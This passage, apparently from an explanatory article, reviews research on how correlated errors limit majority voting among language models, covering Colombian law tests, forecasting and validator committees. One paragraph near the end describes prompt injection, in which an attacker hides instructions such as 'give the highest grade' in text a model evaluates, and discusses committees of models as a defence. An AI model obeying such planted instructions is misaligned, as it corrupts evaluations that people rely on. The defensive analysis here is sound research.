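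The boundary between high-risk and other options is uncertain. The first radiologist marked 33% of the options as high-risk, and a second, who hadn't seen the first one's labels, marked 69%. The rate of unanimous errors doesn't depend on these labels.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Wind and colleagues did not test closed models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law without internet access.

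The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of questions correctly. A majority vote of all 15 models answered 84.3% correctly, which is about 19 more wrong answers. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and the figure isn't comparable with the rates from Kim and colleagues.

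Correlated errors must account for most of the shortfall, as Manrique and colleagues argue. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority on about 98% of questions. Weak models can also outvote a strong one, but that could explain only a smaller part of the shortfall. The vote was still about 10 percentage points more accurate than the average model.

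At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers, but that no unsupervised method of combining them can recover this knowledge. The figure is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Flaws in the test also caused some of the shared failures. Two of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models didn't receive, and another depended on a court ruling issued after their training. One answer option gave a percentage as "thirty" in words but "10" in figures.

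Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Models of similar accuracy were grouped together, regardless of which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This resembles the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, but the measure counts shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes. Gemini and Claude Opus, with accuracies of 90.5% and 86.9%, must give the same answer to at least 77% of the questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

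The closed models in this test are newer than those in the forecasting study below, but neither study covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since. The trend in the leaderboard data suggests that the errors of more accurate models will be even more alike, though only a new test can confirm this.

Voting is also harder with written answers than with multiple-choice ones. On 737 questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness. Two written answers rarely match word for word, so a vote would first need a way to decide which answers mean the same thing.

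### Forecasts from three companies

When models give probabilities instead of choosing an option, we can calculate directly how much averaging helps. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error of a forecast is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

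Three models with this correlation have an effective number of

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18,

so the second and third models together add about a fifth of an independent forecaster. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1 / 0.77, or 1.3.

The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, since Spiro asked about events from 2019 onwards. Removing the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence left the mean correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

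However, models can have highly correlated errors without reasoning alike. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, and each says 50%, give or take 10 percentage points, with independent deviations. The correlation between their errors is still 0.96, because both miss the unpredictable outcome by about the same amount. The effective number of 1.2 correctly describes how little averaging reduces the total error, but part of that error may be unavoidable.

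Some of the models' error was avoidable, since the community of human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the three models. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts does not remove this shared bias.

A similar limit applies to votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, a 2026 paper on choosing members for ensembles of language models, analyses questions with two possible answers. In its *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) model, each voter has a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and the voter errs when the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all voters, so that any two scores have a correlation of ρ. If each voter has an error rate ε below 50%, the error rate of the majority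 approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

as the number of voters grows, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For voters who each err 10% of the time, the limit is 0.5% with ρ = 0.25, 3.5% with ρ = 0.5 and 7.6% with ρ = 0.8. With ρ = 1 it is 10%, and voting achieves nothing.

### Conditions under which votes reduced errors

Votes help more if the members are about equally accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared a mixture of five similarly accurate models with teams of five copies of a single model from the mixture. The mixture's error was 6.6% lower than the teams' average. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than five copies of the most accurate model. The members' average accuracy predicted a mixture's error almost perfectly, while the correlation between the members' errors hardly mattered. This may be because the models differed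 much more in accuracy than in how similar their errors were.

Results were similar on medical questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models answered 88.0% of questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. The best possible committee had four models and reached 89.4%, but finding it required knowing the results in advance. Instead of a vote, the paper recommends sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or asking a second model only when the first is uncertain.

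Another solution is to weight the votes. *Best-of-∞* (2025) combines repeated answers from several models, calculates the best weight for each model, and reports good results on difficult reasoning tasks. Since a weighted vote can give all the weight to the best model, a vote with the best weights can't do worse than that model on the questions used to set them, but it may do worse on new questions.

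How much voting helps also depends on the kind of error. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that voting improved accuracy on arithmetic and on questions about clinical data included in the prompt. Mistakes in such tasks are often slips in calculation or reading, which vary between attempts and so can be outvoted. Voting is less likely to correct a widespread misconception about Colombian law, because the same mistake recurs across attempts.

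Voting can correct a model only where other members disagree with it. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses a vote to combine three models of different architectures that judge how well products match a search. Two of them disagreed on 26.8% of the examples in the most abstract task but only 4.1% in a task where matching words mostly determined the answer. Voting therefore has much more opportunity to change the result in the abstract task, though disagreement doesn't guarantee that the majority is right.

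Voting also appears to help against attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text that a model has to evaluate, for example an order to give it the highest grade. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that committees of models have made such evaluations more robust, probably because an instruction that works on one model may fail on another. It proves that if a majority of the models keep giving the same answer under every small change to an input, the result of the vote stays the same too. This holds even if the models' errors are correlated, but the stable answer can still be wrong. The paper acknowledges that the models' errors cannot be fully independent because their training data overlap.

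The best voting rule depends on which mistakes the members tend to make. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 language models as validators, which judge whether another model's output is valid. Individual validators accepted too many invalid outputs. The researchers compared the validators' verdicts with human labels for the outputs of six models. The largest error across these six was 17.6% for the worst validator and 14.8% for a majority vote that required eight votes for "valid". After they repaired some of the missing verdicts, the vote's largest error fell to 4.8%. The worst validator is a weak baseline, but the drop from 14.8% to 4.8% shows how much a fixed threshold depends on complete data, because if three of the 14 verdicts are missing, eight of the remaining 11 validators must accept an output.

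*Beyond Consensus* proposes a minority veto to counter the validators' leniency. The veto rejects an output if a set small number of validators object. With complete data, a veto by five validators is the same rule as requiring ten votes for "valid". The two differ when verdicts are missing, because a missing verdict counts against the output only under the ten-vote rule. The veto was robust to missing verdicts, and the ten-vote rule did slightly worse. The paper adds that the individual models' biases still limit how many invalid outputs any of these rules can catch.
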